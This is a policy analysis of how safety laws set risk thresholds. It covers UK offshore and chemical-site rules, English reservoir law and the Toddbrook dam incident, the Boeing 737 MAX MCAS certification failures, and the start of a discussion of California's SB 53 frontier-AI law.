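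The rules now in force for most British waters are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015). They define a "current" safety case as one that the authorities have accepted, and an operator may not run a platform without one. An offshore safety case and a COMAH safety report contain similar material, but their legal effects differ. An offshore operator needs acceptance, while a chemical operator only has to wait for the regulator's conclusions, which may be critical without being bad enough to justify a prohibition.

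The offshore rules also define a major accident partly by the number of casualties. The previous version, *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2005), as copied in the legal database vLex, includes any event arising from work that involves "death or serious personal injury to five or more persons". Five serious injuries would qualify even if nobody died, but four deaths from a falling load would not, at least under that clause.

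However, the clause comes at the end of a list and covers only what the earlier items leave out. Those items, which include a helicopter hitting the platform and a diver becoming trapped in a diving bell, have no minimum number of casualties. Because the list names the well-known kinds of accident, nobody has to estimate how many people a helicopter crash would kill before preparing for one. The final clause sets a minimum number for the rest, so the list still covers accidents that the drafters did not think of.

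### What the accident records show

The European Commission counted 11,059 sites covered by the EU's Seveso III directive in 2022. It reports that major accidents averaged fewer than 30 a year between 2005 and 2022, falling to 22 a year in 2019–2022, and treats these low figures as evidence that the directive works. An earlier Commission report also found the directive effective, with room for improvement, according to Agence Europe's *Fewer major industrial accidents thanks to EU’s ‘Seveso III’ directive*.

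The figure of 22 a year is doubtful. It matches the 87 events in the EU's accident database for those four years, but 24 of them were near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) and one was classed as "other". The remaining 62 were major accidents, which is 15.5 a year, or about one a year for every 700 sites.

This lower number does not make the trend more convincing, because the database is incomplete. It omits accidents still under investigation, and countries typically take six months to two years to report an accident. It lists 24 major accidents for 2021 but only six for 2022, and unfinished investigations probably account for much of that drop. The death counts are even less reliable. The Commission's text gives 40 deaths for the four years, but the yearly figures in its chart add up to 24. The chart shows no deaths in 2021, although an explosion at a chemical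 site in Leverkusen, Germany, killed seven people that July. AgenSIR's *Seveso disaster* reports that the Commission cited Leverkusen in July 2026 as a sign that "risks persist".

Even a complete database would not show what the directive had achieved. The directive covers almost all large chemical sites in the EU, so there is no similar group of uncovered sites to compare them with, and plants have changed in many other ways since 1982. The database is still more useful than a count of disasters, because it includes smaller events that happen often enough to learn from. A country must report an accident that kills one person, puts six workers in hospital for a day, or involves 5% of the upper-tier quantity of a substance, and it should also report instructive near misses.

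The records of what authorities do are easier to interpret. The directive requires emergency plans for the areas around upper-tier sites to be tested at least every three years, but in 2022, 21% of the plans had gone longer than that without a test. Governments mostly blamed the COVID-19 pandemic, and some also mentioned shortages of staff and money. Inspectors visited 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69% in the previous period, and 86% of lower-tier sites at least every three years, up from 65%.

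### Just below the threshold

A fixed threshold gives operators a reason to keep their stock just below it. A site with 205 tonnes of LPG and no other listed substance must write a safety report and send information to its neighbours. If the operator cuts its stock to 195 tonnes, it no longer has those duties, although an explosion would be almost as bad.

Legislators want some of this, since the surest way to make a tank less dangerous is to keep less in it. The benefit is smaller if the operator compensates with more frequent tanker deliveries, which move part of the danger onto the roads, where COMAH does not apply.

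The Commission's figures do not show how common this is, because they cover only sites that reach a threshold. Designation also depends on the operator declaring its stock honestly and on time. In a submission about a proposed biogas plant in Lincolnshire, Anwick Parish Council (2026) complained that the applicant had never defined its inventory of hazardous substances, which left it unclear whether COMAH would apply. The complaint gives one side of a planning dispute and is not evidence that the applicant was trying to avoid the rules.

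A second, lower threshold can make the cut-off less abrupt. In Britain a new site needs planning consent once it holds 2 tonnes of hydrogen, while COMAH begins at 5 tonnes (McCann and Gant, 2024, *Hydrogen infrastructure in the UK*). HSE then advises the planning authority on the risk to people nearby, so the authority considers the location even when COMAH does not apply.

### Substances off the list

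On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, set off an explosion of ammonium nitrate that killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders. US workplace rules on process safety require a hazard analysis for listed chemicals, but ammonium nitrate was not on the list, so the store could keep it without that analysis.

Listing the substance would have covered the store only if the threshold quantity had been low enough. The store held roughly 40 to 60 US tons. Under Seveso III, fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate brings a site into the lower tier only at 1,250 tonnes, so a European store with the same stock would also have been exempt unless other substances on site brought it under the directive. For ammonium nitrate that fails to meet its specification, the lower-tier quantity is 10 tonnes. Legislators added that entry after such material exploded at a factory in Toulouse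 in 2001 and killed about thirty people.

McCann and Gant, who work at HSE, describe newer gaps. Legislators set the Seveso quantities before anyone planned liquid hydrogen filling stations in cities. Carbon dioxide can kill people when it escapes in large amounts, but the classification system behind COMAH does not name it as a toxic substance. The new equipment also has little operating history from which to estimate how often it will fail. A list is simplest to apply to substances that industry has used for decades, and the Toulouse entry shows how an overlooked substance may be added.

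### Safety cases written for the regulator

Safety cases avoid this problem in principle, because the operator has to look for every serious danger, not only those on a list. They have since spread to railways and to military aircraft, where their best-known failure occurred, and some researchers propose them for AI.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, a decades-old design flaw that allowed fuel to reach a very hot air duct. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified when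 it presented the work as finished. Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

He traced much of the failure to an assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown successfully for thirty years. People who believed this had little reason to look for a fatal flaw, and they treated writing the safety case as paperwork. The safety case was supposed to correct the kind of complacency that the Baker panel warned of, but the people producing it were complacent too.

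Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and have them written by people who knew the equipment. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would start by looking for dangers instead of setting out to prove that there were none.

A regulator can also check the safety report against the plant. COMAH requires inspections to establish whether the report adequately reflects conditions on the site, and inspectors cannot wait for the operator to send a report before they visit. An inspector can find a missing valve or a disabled alarm. Possible accidents that neither the operator nor the inspector has imagined are much harder to identify, and to do that the regulator needs specialists who know the technology about as well as the company does.

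## High-risk reservoirs in England

Under the *Reservoirs Act 1975*, which Parliament amended in 2010, the Environment Agency can designate a reservoir in England as high-risk if an escape of water from it could endanger human life. The designation assumes that the dam has already failed, so it does not take into account how likely a failure is. *Reservoirs*, the Environment Agency's guide for owners, explains that "high-risk" does not mean that the reservoir is at high risk of failing.

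### What the Act counts as high-risk

In November 1925 a dam failure above Dolgarrog in north Wales killed 16 people. After this and other failures, Parliament passed the first reservoir safety law in 1930. Defra, the government's environment department, reported in *Reservoir Safety in England and Wales* (2013) that no reservoir failure had killed anyone since then, but that there had been several recent near misses. It described dam failures as "low likelihood/high consequence" risks.

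The law originally applied its full duties to every reservoir above a certain size. The 2010 amendments kept the size test and added a test of danger to life, so owners of large reservoirs that are not classed as high-risk now have fewer duties. In England, the size test covers reservoirs that hold at least 25,000 cubic metres of water above the surrounding land, or about ten Olympic swimming pools. The amended Act lowers the threshold to 10,000 cubic metres, which applies in Wales, but ministers have not brought this change into force in England.

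Under section 2C of the *Reservoirs Act 1975*, the agency may designate a reservoir of that size as high-risk if it thinks "human life could be endangered" by an uncontrolled release of water. The threshold is therefore danger to one person, lower than the two deaths in mining law. Most dams that could kill one person could kill many, but a reservoir above a single farmhouse can also qualify.

The words "in the event of" mean that designation does not depend on how likely a failure is. A reservoir owner therefore cannot avoid it by showing that the dam is sound, whereas a mine operator can leave out a hazard that has no "reasonable potential" to cause deaths. Likelihood could still matter under the Act if ministers make regulations exempting reservoirs that meet certain conditions, which may concern how the dam was built or is maintained.

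### Designation from a flood map

The agency considers designation after the owner registers the reservoir. It uses flood maps based on computer models of where the water would go if the dam failed. If the modelled flood reaches homes or other places where people are likely to be, the agency has grounds to think that lives could be in danger. The government guidance *Reservoir flood maps* describes a high-risk reservoir as one predicted to put lives at risk "in the very unlikely event" of a failure. The dam's condition does not affect this prediction, because the model assumes that the dam has already failed.

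If the agency intends to designate a reservoir as high-risk, it sends the owner a provisional notice with its reasons and a period for reply. The owner can submit evidence, such as a survey showing that high ground would protect the only house on the map. The agency must consider the reply before making a final decision. An owner who still disagrees can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, an independent court-like body, which must confirm or cancel the designation.

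This procedure takes the decision away from the party that would pay for the extra duties. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission a similar role by letting it designate AI models as posing systemic risk. The reservoir procedure also keeps disputes fairly narrow. The owner and the agency can argue about the depth of a flood or the use of a building, but neither has to prove whether a dam's chance of failing is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

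The agency runs some reservoirs itself, so it is the duty holder for those reservoirs and also decides whether to designate them as high-risk. The Act's provisions on the enforcement authority do not apply to reservoirs that the agency operates wholly within England.

England had 2,146 large raised reservoirs in March 2025, according to the government's policy paper *Reservoir safety reform programme* (2025). Not all of them are high-risk. The paper estimates that dam failures could put about 2.6 million people at risk.

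### Engineers and compulsory works

Designation mainly brings in closer supervision by engineers. The table gives the main duties in the agency's guide.

| Duty of the owner or operator | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register the reservoir and report incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare and test an emergency flood plan for the site | Yes | Yes |
| Always have a supervising engineer | No | Yes |
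| Have an independent engineer inspect the reservoir | No | At least every ten years |
| Carry out the safety works that the inspecting engineer recommends | No | Yes, by the engineer's deadline |
| Carry out recommended maintenance | No | Yes |

The supervising engineer monitors the reservoir between inspections and writes a statement at least once a year on whether the owner is following the inspecting engineer's recommendations. Both engineers must belong to official panels. The Secretary of State appoints panel members with advice from a committee of the Institution of Civil Engineers.

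Section 10 of the *Reservoirs Act 1975* sets out when an inspecting engineer counts as independent. The engineer may work for the owner as a consultant but not as an employee. The engineer also cannot have been responsible for building or altering the reservoir, or be a business partner or colleague of the person who was. This prevents engineers from judging their own work. But the owner still chooses and pays the engineer, who may hope for more work from the same client.

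An owner must complete any works the inspector recommends in the interests of safety within the stated period, and missing the deadline is an offence. A qualified engineer, who may be the inspector, must supervise the works and certify that the owner has carried them out. Section 10 does not let the owner refuse because the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, although the test in *Edwards* might allow this. An owner who disagrees with a recommendation can refer it to an independent engineer acting as referee. At the next inspection, the engineer must check whether the owner completed all the earlier safety works, and either recommend any unfinished works again or explain why they are no longer necessary.

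The Environment Agency enforces these duties. If the owner has not arranged an inspection, the agency can order them to appoint an engineer within 28 days. It can also order overdue safety works, or arrange them itself and charge the owner. Engineers judge whether a dam is safe; Defra's 2013 report described the agency's role as enforcing the legislation, not supplying engineering judgment. A regulator with this role may miss a poor inspection, even though it can easily spot a late one.

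### Acting in an emergency

The agency can intervene directly when a dam is in danger. Until July 2013, section 16 of the *Reservoirs Act 1975* allowed the authority to take whatever measures it considered proper if a reservoir appeared unsafe and people or property needed immediate protection. The authority first had to appoint a qualified engineer to advise it, and the owner had to pay the reasonable costs. The power covered every large raised reservoir, so a mistake in designation did not stop the authority from acting. The agency's current guide says the agency acts in an emergency if the owner is unavailable or incapable.

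A reservoir is harder to shut down than a chemical plant because the water stays behind the dam until someone releases it. Lowering the level requires working valves or large pumps, and it may take days. Owners therefore have to maintain the valves and write flood plans well before an emergency.

### Toddbrook

Toddbrook Reservoir lies above the town of Whaley Bridge in Derbyshire and supplies water to a canal. On 1 August 2019, heavy rain sent water down the dam's auxiliary spillway, a concrete channel that carries away floodwater. Some of the concrete slabs collapsed, and the water washed out part of the earth embankment underneath. The authorities evacuated about 1,500 people, and nobody died. A Royal Air Force helicopter dropped bags of stone into the hole while crews pumped water out of the reservoir, and the dam held.

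The reservoir was already designated high-risk, and an independent engineer had inspected it in November 2018, less than nine months earlier. The government asked David Balmforth, a civil engineer, to lead a review. His first report, in 2020, concluded that the most likely cause was the spillway's poor design, made worse by intermittent maintenance. His second, in 2021, examined the whole safety regime. The Environment Agency's *Reservoir Safety Reform Programme* states that Toddbrook met legal standards but "was not safe".

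The agency had correctly designated the dam as high-risk, but there were weaknesses in how engineers and the owner dealt with it afterwards. Decades of ordinary use had not shown how the spillway would behave in a severe flood, and a flaw in the original design is harder to spot than a crack or a blocked drain. An inspector has to assess whether the structure would survive conditions it has never faced, which may mean finding old drawings and redoing the calculations.

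Balmforth's review also recommended giving the Environment Agency powers to challenge inspection reports, annual statements, risk assessments and management plans, according to the agency's *Changes already implemented*. In its 2025 policy paper, the government also proposes spot checks of reservoirs. These changes would require the agency to employ people who can judge engineering arguments, and the government acknowledges in the paper that reservoir engineers are in limited supply.

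### From two classes to four

Current law treats a reservoir above one farmhouse the same as one above a town. Balmforth's review recommended dividing high-risk reservoirs into three hazard classes and inspecting the most hazardous more often. The government accepted this in principle, according to a July 2022 ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2022). Scotland already has high, medium and low classes. Its regulator, SEPA, says it takes a precautionary approach when it is uncertain whether a failure would threaten life.

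The proposal for England and Wales has since grown to four classes. *Developing a new hazard classification for Reservoir Safety in England and Wales* (Shaw, French and Morgan) describes how the project reviewed reservoir laws abroad and other high-risk industries in Britain before testing possible schemes. In an October letter to Baroness McIntosh, a member of the House of Lords, Defra (2025) explained that class 1 would have more duties than today's high-risk category. Class 4 would have fewer compulsory duties than the current regime, and classes 2 and 3 would fall in between. Owners would also have to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable at all times, as chemical operators do. Workshops on the new management plans have included a reservoir safety case.

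The government also wants to change the regime's legal basis. Its preferred option in 2025 was to bring reservoirs under the environmental permitting rules that already cover many industrial sites. Operators under those rules generally need a permit, which the regulator can suspend or revoke. The regulator has no such power over reservoirs under the current Act, although revoking a permit would not by itself remove the stored water.

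None of these proposals is law yet. The government planned a public consultation for autumn 2025, then postponed it until later in 2026 while officials checked that the proposals would support growth and avoid disproportionate costs for farmers and water customers. The Environment Agency's *Consultation Process* lists the approvals needed before the consultation can begin, including from ministers and a Cabinet committee, and says the prime minister's office decides the final timing. In a December 2025 letter, Defra said it expected the first stage of change, secondary legislation, in 2027/8, depending on the consultation. The agency still puts every reservoir it designates into the same high-risk class, more than seven years after Toddbrook.

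### Whether to ignore likelihood

The strong safety record since 1930 might seem to show that most dams do not need special duties. But, as with refineries and mines, a long run without a disaster is weak evidence about any particular site. Suppose that England and Wales had 2,000 large reservoirs throughout the 83 years from 1930 to 2013. Ten of them had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a failure that killed someone, and the others were perfectly safe. The chance of no deaths in the whole period would be

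(1 − 0.001)^(10 × 83) ≈ 0.44

A record without deaths would therefore be quite likely even with ten dangerous dams, and it would not show which ten they were. Finding them requires inspections. If owners could avoid designation by showing that failure was unlikely, the law would exempt them from the very inspections needed to show it. The owner of Toddbrook, for example, could have pointed out that its dam met legal standards.

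Ignoring likelihood has drawbacks, though. Suppose two dams would each kill 50 people if they failed, but one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each year and the other has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The weaker dam causes 0.05 expected deaths a year, a hundred times as many as the sound one, yet both owners have the same basic duties. Since engineers are scarce, time spent on the sound dam may delay work on the weak one. The owner of a small farm reservoir may also have to pay for engineers indefinitely, however well built the dam is. And because the test depends on who lives below the dam, new houses in the valley could bring an unchanged reservoir into the category.

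The law reduces these effects after designation. An inspecting engineer can recommend that the next inspection take place in less than ten years, and an owner must carry out safety works only if the engineer finds that they are needed. A weak dam should therefore receive more attention than a strong one, provided that the engineer recognises the weakness.

More hazard classes would not solve this problem, because they would still rank reservoirs by hazard. They would separate a reservoir above a farmhouse from one above a town, but two dams above the same town would probably be in the same class whatever their condition. Mott MacDonald's *Review of the Existing Risk Methodology* (2020) considered ways to assess a dam's overall likelihood of failure. Such estimates would help decide which dam to inspect or repair first, but they are a poor reason to exempt a dam, since an error could leave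 people living below a weak dam that no engineer has to inspect.

Designation by consequence alone suits reservoirs because the consequences of a dam failure are fairly predictable. An engineer knows roughly how much water a reservoir holds, which way it would flow and where people live. The flood map can still be wrong, but it is much easier to check than an estimate of how often a particular dam will fail. For hazards whose consequences are as uncertain as their likelihood, leaving likelihood out would still leave the consequences in dispute.

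## Aircraft systems and the Boeing 737 MAX

English reservoir law applies regardless of how likely a dam is to fail. The rules for airliners, by contrast, classify failures by how severe their results would be and set a lower limit on likelihood for each more severe class. The manufacturer normally judges the severity. Boeing placed a fault in the 737 MAX's new flight-control software below the most severe class. Two crashes involving that software killed 346 people.

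### Severity classes and their probabilities

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the designs of large aircraft in the United States. Section 25.1309 of its regulations covers most aircraft systems, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an accepted way to comply. The manufacturer first lists "failure conditions", which are the effects that failures or errors could have on the aircraft and the people in or near it. Loss of all hydraulic power is one example. The manufacturer then puts each condition into one of five classes. Conditions with no effect on safety have no limit on their probability, and the table gives the limits for the other four classes. The last column applies each limit to an imaginary fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, for a total of 15 million hours a year.

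| Class | Typical effect | Highest likelihood allowed | Limit per flight hour | Events a year in the fleet, at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | Probable | about 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | about 1 in 100,000 | 150 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, an overloaded crew, or a serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | about 1 in 10 million | 1.5 |
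| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | about 1 in 1 billion | 0.015 |

The top severity class starts at two deaths, as in mining law, so a failure that would destroy an airliner with 400 people on board has the same limit as one that would kill two people.

At the limit, the imaginary fleet would suffer a given catastrophic condition about once in 67 years, with a 36% chance of at least one occurrence in thirty years. Yet *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* defines an extremely improbable condition as one not expected to occur during the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type. For a fleet this large, the numerical limit is less strict than the definition. The FAA treats the calculation as only part of the evidence and does not accept it alone if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

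### Where one in a billion came from

The figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours, and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They therefore wanted fewer than one such accident in 10 million hours from Concorde's systems. Adding up the risk from every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

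10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers. The numbers are based on a rough accident rate and a guess at how many ways an aircraft can fail. An aircraft with 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions could meet the limit for each one and still have ten times the intended total risk.

Even with 100 conditions, each exactly at the limit, the imaginary fleet would have 1.5 catastrophes a year. The FAA says the figures are not targets for the accident rate. It attributes the acceptable safety record to using the figures together with engineering judgment and "fail-safe" design, which means assuming that parts will fail and making sure the aircraft survives.

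### The single-failure rule

The most important fail-safe requirement is that the failure of a single part must not cause a catastrophe, however reliable the part is. A manufacturer cannot satisfy this rule by showing that a valve fails only once in 10 billion hours, because the estimate might be wrong. It has to provide a second valve or some other protection. The rule has a narrow exception for failures so implausible that any experienced person would dismiss them, but the manufacturer may not use a probability calculation to argue that a failure qualifies.

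Installing a second part as a backup helps only if the two parts fail independently. Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, well below the limit for catastrophic failures. But if one failure in a hundred comes from something that disables both sensors, such as ice, the chance rises to about 1 in 10 million. Under the rule, any set of failures therefore counts as one failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent.

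A backup may also have failed already without anyone noticing, which engineers call a latent failure. If a backup fails silently once in a million hours on average, checking it every 1,000 hours keeps the chance that it is not working to about 1 in 1,000. The main part must then fail no more than once in a million hours for the combination to meet the limit for catastrophic failures.

The single-failure rule was a principle in FAA guidance long before section 25.1309 stated it explicitly. The section's earlier wording, reproduced by CustomsMobile, required conditions that would prevent safe flight and landing to be extremely improbable, but did not separately exclude single failures. European regulators adopted a revised version of the section in 2003. The FAA followed with *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that also tightened the limits on latent failures. The FAA explained that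 aircraft systems had become much more integrated since regulators set the original criteria in 1970.

These rules deal with failures and honest errors. A manufacturer must consider events outside the aircraft, such as lightning and bird strikes, but not sabotage.

### How a manufacturer chooses the class

Early in the design, the manufacturer carries out a functional hazard assessment. Engineers go through each function of the aircraft and ask what would happen if it stopped working or malfunctioned. They also consider combinations, since two minor failures can be dangerous together. The manufacturer then proposes a severity class for each failure condition, and the FAA has to find that the finished design complies.

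The class determines how thoroughly engineers must assess a condition. A major condition in a familiar system may need little more than a comparison with earlier aircraft, while a catastrophic one usually needs a detailed analysis. The class also determines how rigorously engineers must develop software. They cannot test every state of a complex program, so they rely on a disciplined process of writing and checking its requirements. Classifying a condition as less severe than it is can therefore reduce the scrutiny that might have revealed the error.

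A fault's classification often depends on how the pilots would respond. If they can recognise and correct it easily, the manufacturer may treat its effects as less severe. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. Instead, the analysis may assume that the pilots succeed if the warning is recognisable and the response does not overload them. A manufacturer can therefore classify a fault as less than catastrophic without anyone estimating how often pilots would fail to correct it. The guidance does warn manufacturers not to use pilots in place of a suitable design.

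Letting the manufacturer judge first spares the regulator from hiring a similar staff of engineers. But the manufacturer also pays for every extra sensor and every month of delay. (AI developers face a similar conflict when they set their own risk thresholds.)

### What Boeing assumed about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier models, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). When the nose rose too far, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It detected this from the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at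 a time.

After the second crash, the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the certification. Their findings, in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), show how much the safety case for MCAS depended on the pilots. (The experts are referred to below as the JATR.)

Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a fault: one second to recognise it and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move

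0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. The three-second figure came from guidance for test flights, and went back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The JATR found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on response times. A test pilot knows which fault is coming, whereas an airline pilot on an ordinary flight does not. In a NASA study, experienced airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event.

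Boeing had some evidence from its own testing that four seconds was too short. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took about ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault and considered the result "catastrophic". Assuming a ten-second response instead of a four-second one would have moved the fault from a lower class, where the design could depend on one sensor, to the catastrophic class, where the single-failure rule would have excluded that design.

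Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction as hazardous in part of the range of speeds and manoeuvres that the aircraft could fly. For ordinary flight, it used the less severe class of major, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. To assess the hazardous case, Boeing multiplied the probability of a malfunction by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in that part of the range. A malfunction that occurred once in 10,000 flight hours could then meet the hazardous limit of once in 10 million. The JATR objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests and that using it to calculate this probability was not standard practice.

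### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that a badly calibrated sensor had overstated the angle of attack. MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain brought it back up more than twenty times before the crew lost control. A review by the FAA (2021) lists MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues the redesign had to address.

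The faulty sensor also set off other warnings, including a shaking control column and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had tested the pilots' response to a moving stabiliser, but not with all these warnings at once. The pilots' manual also did not explain MCAS. Boeing had removed the description from a draft, and the JATR found that, as a result, the FAA board that decides on pilot training did not fully understand the system.

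The day before, another crew had flown the same Lion Air aircraft with the same fault and completed the flight after switching off electrical power to the stabiliser. Their success shows that pilots could handle the fault, as Boeing had assumed. But rating a fault below catastrophic is safe only if almost every crew can handle it, including one that is surprised, busy and unaware that the system exists.

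Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual. It left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on the software. In an internal risk analysis that December, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. One sensor had again given a false reading. The crew did switch off power to the stabiliser, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel enough to correct the stabiliser's position. After power was restored, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft earlier, but did so only on 13 March, after this second crash.

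### Changes that did not reopen the assessment

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight testing, it extended the system to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Indonesian investigators reported that the maximum movement per activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The JATR concluded that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessments as MCAS changed, and had not identified the possible effects on the crew's workload.

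The rules for modified aircraft made this easier to miss. The FAA certified the MAX as a new version of the 737, which it had first approved in 1967, so Boeing only had to assess each change and the parts of the aircraft it affected. The angle-of-attack sensors fell outside the assessment because they were unchanged from the previous model and MCAS did not affect them, even though their readings affected MCAS. The JATR recommended that manufacturers also assess the parts that affect a change, and that they start from the whole aircraft, including its crew.

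Delegation weakened the remaining check. US law lets the FAA delegate the inspection and approval of designs to qualified people outside the agency. At Boeing, company employees did much of this work, and a small FAA office oversaw them. The office delegated a high percentage of the approvals for the MAX. Some of the office's engineers had limited experience with important parts of the design, and the JATR heard reports of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

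Information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. The JATR believed that if the agency's technical staff had fully understood the system, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis of this new use of the stabiliser. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface at the tail that pilots use to raise the nose.

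Investigators disagreed about how much delegation itself was to blame. The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, described "grossly insufficient oversight" and regulatory capture, meaning the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to regulate. The JATR thought that even extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays closely involved. The evidence about MCAS fits the JATR's view fairly well. The FAA could not challenge the classification because it did not know enough about the system, and doing more of the paperwork itself would not necessarily have changed that.

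Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee took two crashes of a compliant aircraft within five months as proof that the regulations were inadequate. Boeing's unusual probability calculation casts some doubt on whether the aircraft did comply. But a design can satisfy every rule for its class and still be dangerous if it was assigned to the wrong class.

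### The 2020 Act and later reviews

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how the system can fail. The FAA must review and validate assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates decisions on critical design features. It must also approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the Act prohibits manufacturers from interfering with their work.

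Other changes took longer. The FAA's 2024 guidance carries out an instruction in the Act to make manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilot response times. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement for a safety management system to aircraft manufacturers. Such a system is an organised process for finding and controlling hazards across a company.

In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had reorganised its delegated certification work to make interference less likely, but the panel concluded that managers could still retaliate against the employees who did that work, for instance through decisions about pay.

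The manufacturer still makes the initial classification of each failure condition. The single-failure rule is now explicit, but it applies only to catastrophic failure conditions, so it would not have stopped Boeing from using one sensor for a condition rated hazardous or major. When a manufacturer modifies an existing aircraft, it must at least evaluate how the change affects the earlier safety assessment. For some modifications, the FAA accepts a simple statement that the earlier assessment still applies.

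## California's fifty-person test and the New York and Illinois laws

Boeing judged how dangerous a fault in its flight-control software would be, but the FAA still had to approve the aircraft. California leaves even more to the companies that build the largest AI models, which do not need anyone's approval to release them. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires the biggest of these companies to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk", a term that covers harm to more than 50 people in a single incident, and to follow what they publish. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States.

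### Which companies and models it covers

AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the full text of SB 53 in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A foundation model learns from a broad range of data and can adapt to many different tasks.

A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a language model as 6 × the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) × the number of tokens (the pieces of text that the model learns from). For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives

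6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶

which is above the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 0.9 × 10²⁶, just below it. The developer must also count any later training that it applies to the model, so it cannot avoid the law by splitting the work into stages.

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it begins to train such a model. It has more duties, as a "large frontier developer", if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In 2025 the San Francisco Public Press listed five companies above both thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

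Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. The experts Newsom had asked for advice on regulating frontier AI warned against tests based on the size of the developer. They cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential model. Computing power is also an imperfect measure, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer. Under the final Act, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature has to pass them.

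### The definition of catastrophic risk

A risk is catastrophic under SB 53 only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is "foreseeable and material".
- By developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, the developer would "materially contribute" to the harm.
- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property.
- The harm arises from "a single incident".
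- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

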